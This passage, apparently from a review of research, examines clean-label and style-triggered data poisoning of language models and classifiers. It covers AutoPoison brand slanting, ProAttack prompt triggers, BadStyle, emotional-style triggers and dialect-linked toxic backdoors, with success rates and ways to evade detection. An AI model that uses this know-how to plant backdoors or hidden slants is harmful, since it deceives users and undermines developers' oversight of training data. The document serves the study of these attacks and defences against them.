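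Having to use correct answers may hinder an attacker less than having to use correct labels. A classifier can predict the label "non-abusive" from the words of a friendly comment, so it gains little from learning the trigger. But a request for dinner-party ideas gives a model little reason to expect an answer that recommends a particular restaurant chain. Suppose a model would normally mention the chain in one such answer out of a thousand. By the gradient argument for classifiers, a training answer that mentions it pushes the model with a strength of about 0.999, compared with 0.02 for the easy poison in the earlier example. If the chain appears only in answers to instructions written in a rare style, that style is the best predictor of the mention. This is only an argument by analogy, and none of the experiments below tests it directly.

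### AutoPoison: plausible answers with a slant

Shu and colleagues call their method AutoPoison. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a request to work in a brand name, and sends both to a language model, here GPT-3.5. The attacker then discards the added request and plants the original instruction with the slanted answer. In a second version, the added request tells the language model to explain why it cannot help.

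AutoPoison has no trigger, so it does not plant a backdoor as defined here. The poisoned model may mention the brand to any user, which makes the attack useful for advertising but easier to discover.

Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the 52,000 instructions in the training set, or 520 to 5,200. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written questions from a different dataset. The models mentioned the brand, McDonald's, more often as the amount of poison increased. AutoPoison also had more effect than a hand-made version that inserted "at McDonald's" at a random place in each answer.

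In the main experiments, which used OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger models mentioned the brand more often. Among three models of similar size, Llama 2 resisted the attack better than the first Llama and the largest OPT model when the poisoning rate was 5% or less.

Shu and colleagues also had two language models grade the planted answers out of ten on a standard set of questions. This is the closest they come to testing whether a reviewer would accept those answers.

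| Answers | Graded by GPT-3.5 | Graded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| With the brand name | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Refusals | 6.7 | 4.4 |

The answers with the brand name would probably pass as clean, since GPT-4 scored them almost the same as the clean ones. It scored the refusals far lower, so only the brand version comes close to being clean-label in the stricter sense. Even so, a model trained on the slanted brand answers can make factual errors. One poisoned model harmlessly suggested a McDonald's theme for a dinner party, but when asked for famous Swedish companies, it listed McDonald's, an American company, first.

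The evidence that the poison did no other damage is weak. The poisoned models scored 25.4% on a broad test of knowledge, the same as the clean model, but each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The clean model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, was already so close to chance that poisoning could hardly have lowered its score.

A later design, *AutoBackdoor* (2025), adds a trigger, though it is still a phrase rather than a style. A language-model agent first writes a phrase that suits the topic, then writes an answer that serves the attacker but should be hard to tell from clean data.

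### ProAttack: the wording of the prompt as the trigger

ProAttack keeps its labels correct in the strict sense, but the original version attacks classifiers. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) targets classifiers whose developer adds a short prompt to every text, such as a question about its sentiment. The attacker uses one wording of the prompt for some texts from the target class and a different wording for all the others. The model learns to associate the first wording with the target class, so the attacker can later add that wording to the front of any text to make the model assign it to that class.

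The table gives results for BERT with full-sized training sets. OLID is a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts | Share of the training set | Success, smaller BERT | Success, larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 | 14% | 100% | 99.9% |
| OLID | 1,000 | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News | 9,000 | 7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. These poisoning rates are high compared with LLMBkd's 1%, although Zhao and colleagues found that the attack's success rate quickly passed 90% as they added poison.

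They also tested much smaller training sets, with 16 texts per class for most datasets and 24 for OLID. With GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, six poisons gave a success rate above 95% on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a second set of film reviews, the rate was only 64%, although the paper's text lists it among the successes.

The attack needs only a handful of poisons, as Help Net Security reported, but six texts are 19% of the 32 in the SST-2 version and more than a third of those in the target class. The victim model's clean accuracy was also only 76%, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes.

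ProAttack's trigger, like the sentence Addsent inserts, is the same string every time. It is less conspicuous because a prompt is expected there, but a developer who groups the training texts by prompt and counts the labels would still find it at once. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) criticises ProAttack because its prompts are specific to one task and written by hand, and handwritten triggers tend to be weaker than those found by automatic search.

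The attacker needs some control over the prompts as well as the texts. Zhao Shuai, the first author, told Help Net Security that an attacker could gain this control through shared prompt templates, which many developers copy from public sources.

A 2025 extension attacks a model that generates text, in this case summaries of radiology reports. The trigger is an everyday way of asking for a summary. According to NTU Singapore, the poisoned model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when the request had that wording. The attack is clean-label only if the planted reports all described patients who really needed no treatment, and neither NTU Singapore nor Help Net Security gives enough detail about the training summaries to tell. If those summaries were correct, this is the best evidence so far that a clean-label backdoor can work on written answers, though with a fixed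 wording as the trigger.

### BadStyle: the same rewriting by a stronger attacker

BadStyle, an attack by Wei and colleagues, is the closest to LLMBkd in how it makes its trigger. It uses LLaMA-3.1 to rewrite texts in one of six styles.

The rest of the attack is quite different. The planted answer is a normal answer followed by a sentence that sends the reader to a website, and a reviewer would notice that sentence. In this scenario, the attacker also trains and releases the model, rather than only supplying data. A company then uses the model to process support tickets, and the attacker submits tickets in the trigger style.

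Wei and colleagues compared LLaMA-3.1's rewrites with those of STRAP, the style-transfer model behind StyleBkd, on 200 news items in three styles. LLaMA-3.1's rewrites had much higher success rates and lower perplexity. But the test used a hidden prompt instead of poisoned training. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to respond differently to texts in the trigger style, so the test measured how easily GPT-3.5 could recognise each style. The result fits the 2023 comparison on classifiers, where STRAP often barely changed the text.

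For the training experiments, Wei and colleagues used 500 instructions, of which about 100 (20%) were poisoned. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA, first with the ordinary training objective and then with one changed to directly reward the planted sentence. The table gives success rates on 200 test instructions.

| Trigger | Mistral | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B | LLaMA-3.1 | LLaMA-3.1, changed objective |
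|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.5% | 91.5% | 95% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.5% | 67% | 85% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Biblical | 91.5% | 69% | 92.5% | 50.5% | 96% |
| Poetic | 92% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 10.5% | 73.5% |
| Shakespearean | 81.5% | 74.5% | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Step-by-step | 86.5% | 64.5% | 77.5% | 1.5% | 94% |
| Informal | 59% | 69% | 65% | 8% | 90.5% |
| Legal | 58% | 64% | 70.5% | 2% | 63% |
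| ChatGPT's own wording | 37.5% | 54% | 52.5% | 6.5% | 17% |

The fourth column matters most for an attacker who can only contribute data, because the developer chooses the training objective. On LLaMA-3.1, five of the six styles worked at most 11% of the time with ordinary training, despite a very high poisoning rate. The model learned almost nothing from the step-by-step style, which worked 1.5% of the time, while the planted sentence appeared in 0.5% of answers to ordinary instructions.

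LLaMA-3.1 is the exception. On the other three models, the six styles had success rates of 58% to 92.5% after ordinary training. These rates are well below LLMBkd's near-perfect rates against classifiers, but high enough for an attacker who can submit the same request several times.

The individual figures are also uncertain. Wei and colleagues later repeated the training ten times for each trigger, apparently with the changed objective, and biblical style on LLaMA-3.1 averaged 68% instead of the earlier 96%. Any one entry in the table could therefore be far off by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain low rates for five styles at once.

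Wei and colleagues blame the length of the answers. In ordinary training, the loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is the average over all of them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(w_i \mid \text{instruction},\, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

If a 150-token answer ends with a planted 12-token sentence, that sentence accounts for only 8% of the terms in the loss. The trigger, which is the instruction's style, matters for even fewer. The planted sentence is always the same, so once the model has written the first word, it can predict the rest without using the instruction. The style matters mainly for predicting whether the answer stops or continues with the planted sentence. A classifier's loss, by contrast, consists entirely of the decision that the attacker wants to influence.

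This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rare-word trigger reached 98.5% on LLaMA-3.1 with the same planted sentence. A weak training signal seems to be enough for a trigger that is easy to recognise, but not always for a diffuse one. It might also matter that LLaMA-3.1 wrote the restyled instructions itself, because its own style may not be distinctive enough to act as a trigger, although ChatGPT's rewrites did no better on that model.

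### Triggers that fire on ordinary requests

A backdoor in a chatbot can also fail by appearing too often. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving the models 200 support tickets, a kind of text that was not in the poisoned training data. The models had apparently been trained with the changed procedure, so the success rates are weak evidence about an attack through data alone. The table gives the range across the four models.

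| Trigger | Planted sentence on triggered tickets | Planted sentence on ordinary tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 97% to 100% | 1% to 2.5% |
| Shakespearean | 94% to 98.5% | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Informal | 81.5% to 92% | 2% to 9.5% |
| Poetic | 93.5% to 100% | 3% to 17% |
| Step-by-step | 86.5% to 100% | 2.5% to 36.5% |
| Legal | 88% to 97.5% | 11% to 73.5% |
| ChatGPT's own wording | 54.5% to 98.5% | 15% to 97.5% |

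When the trigger was ChatGPT's plain rewriting, DeepSeek-14B added the planted sentence to 98.5% of the triggered tickets and 97.5% of the ordinary ones, so the backdoor activated almost equally often with or without the trigger. A developer would probably notice this soon after deployment.

On the original kind of instruction, the same model had added the sentence to only 11.5% of ordinary inputs. The rate was probably higher on the tickets because people asking a company for help tend to write in complete, polite sentences, as ChatGPT does, and some sound rather legal, though almost none write in biblical English. A style therefore has to be rare both in the training data and in the texts that the finished model will receive, and someone who poisons a public dataset may not know what those texts will be.

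### Style triggers planted through data alone

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports more success for an attacker who uses BadStyle's methods but does not control training. A language model rewrites instructions in an emotional style, such as hostile impatience or humility, and the attacker replaces their answers with the same fixed text. When 364 of about 36,400 instructions (1%) were poisoned and the developer used ordinary fine-tuning, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

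The result does not seem to depend on older models being easier to poison. On news classification, where the attacker chose the planted labels regardless of the text, a poison rate of 0.5% gave a 100% success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a close relative of the model that resisted BadStyle. The difference more likely comes from the kind of answer planted. A fixed text that replaces the whole answer changes the first word, while BadStyle's sentence comes after a long normal answer. The emotional attack also used more than three times as many poisoned examples as BadStyle.

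The researchers tested whether the backdoor was triggered by emotional language or by the capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji that go with it. When they rewrote emotional instructions in neutral language, the success rate fell to zero. When they removed only the typographical signs, it stayed at 93%, so the emotional style was enough by itself. But adding those signs to neutral instructions triggered the backdoor 45% of the time on average, and 66% on Qwen2.5, so the paper is wrong to conclude that the signs alone cannot trigger it.

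After four more rounds of training on clean data, the attack still worked 94% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

A trigger can also be a style that many people use naturally. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) had GPT-4o write instructions in African American Vernacular English, paired them with toxic, stereotyped answers, and mixed them into ordinary instruction data. Speakers of the dialect would set off this backdoor without meaning to.

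Their results are erratic. The table gives an automatic toxicity score for answers to instructions in the dialect.

| Poisons, clean examples | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 40, about 4,000 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 200, about 4,000 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| 50, 15,000 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| 100, 15,000 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 200, 15,000 | 66.1 | 2.4 |

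Abbas and colleagues conclude that even a little poison raises toxicity and that larger models are more vulnerable. But most poisoned versions of the larger model scored lower for toxicity than the unpoisoned version, and the smaller model was more toxic than the larger one in half of the poisoned comparisons. The experiment does show that 200 poisons sometimes have a large effect for the dialect and a much weaker one for standard English. In the last row, the smaller model scored 66.1 for the dialect and 7.4 for standard English.

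Attackers can also poison preference data, in which annotators mark which of two answers is better and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Abbas and colleagues describe an attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator reverses some of these choices so that the model writes unusually long answers when a prompt starts with a trigger word. This attack is not clean-label, because the reversed choices are wrong labels. A clean-label version would need pairs where the preferred answer really is better. Abbas and colleagues also describe PoisonBench, a set of tests in which models often responded to trigger variations that had not appeared in training. That suggests a trigger in preference data need not be one exact string, but it doesn't test whether a writing style can serve as a trigger.

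### What an attacker with only data could expect

An attacker who can only contribute training examples can reasonably expect a style trigger to work if the planted answers can be blatant. But blatant answers are easy to find. The 364 poisons in the emotional attack all had the same answer, so a routine search for duplicates would expose them, and a reviewer would see that the answers ignored the instructions. A toxicity filter would remove toxic answers.

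Acceptable answers would remove those clues. The attacker could aim for a slant like AutoPoison's, which GPT-4 barely penalised, and confine it to instructions in one style. The argument from gradients suggests that a model could learn this, because the instructions do not call for the slant. BadStyle's results on LLaMA-3.1 cast doubt on this, since a small change within a long answer may be too weak a signal for the model to learn a diffuse trigger.

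A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would add training examples that pair instructions in a rare style, such as biblical English, with slanted but acceptable answers. They would then train several models as usual and count how often the slant appears with and without the style. They would also need to give the same instructions to an unpoisoned model, because the style may change the answers by itself.
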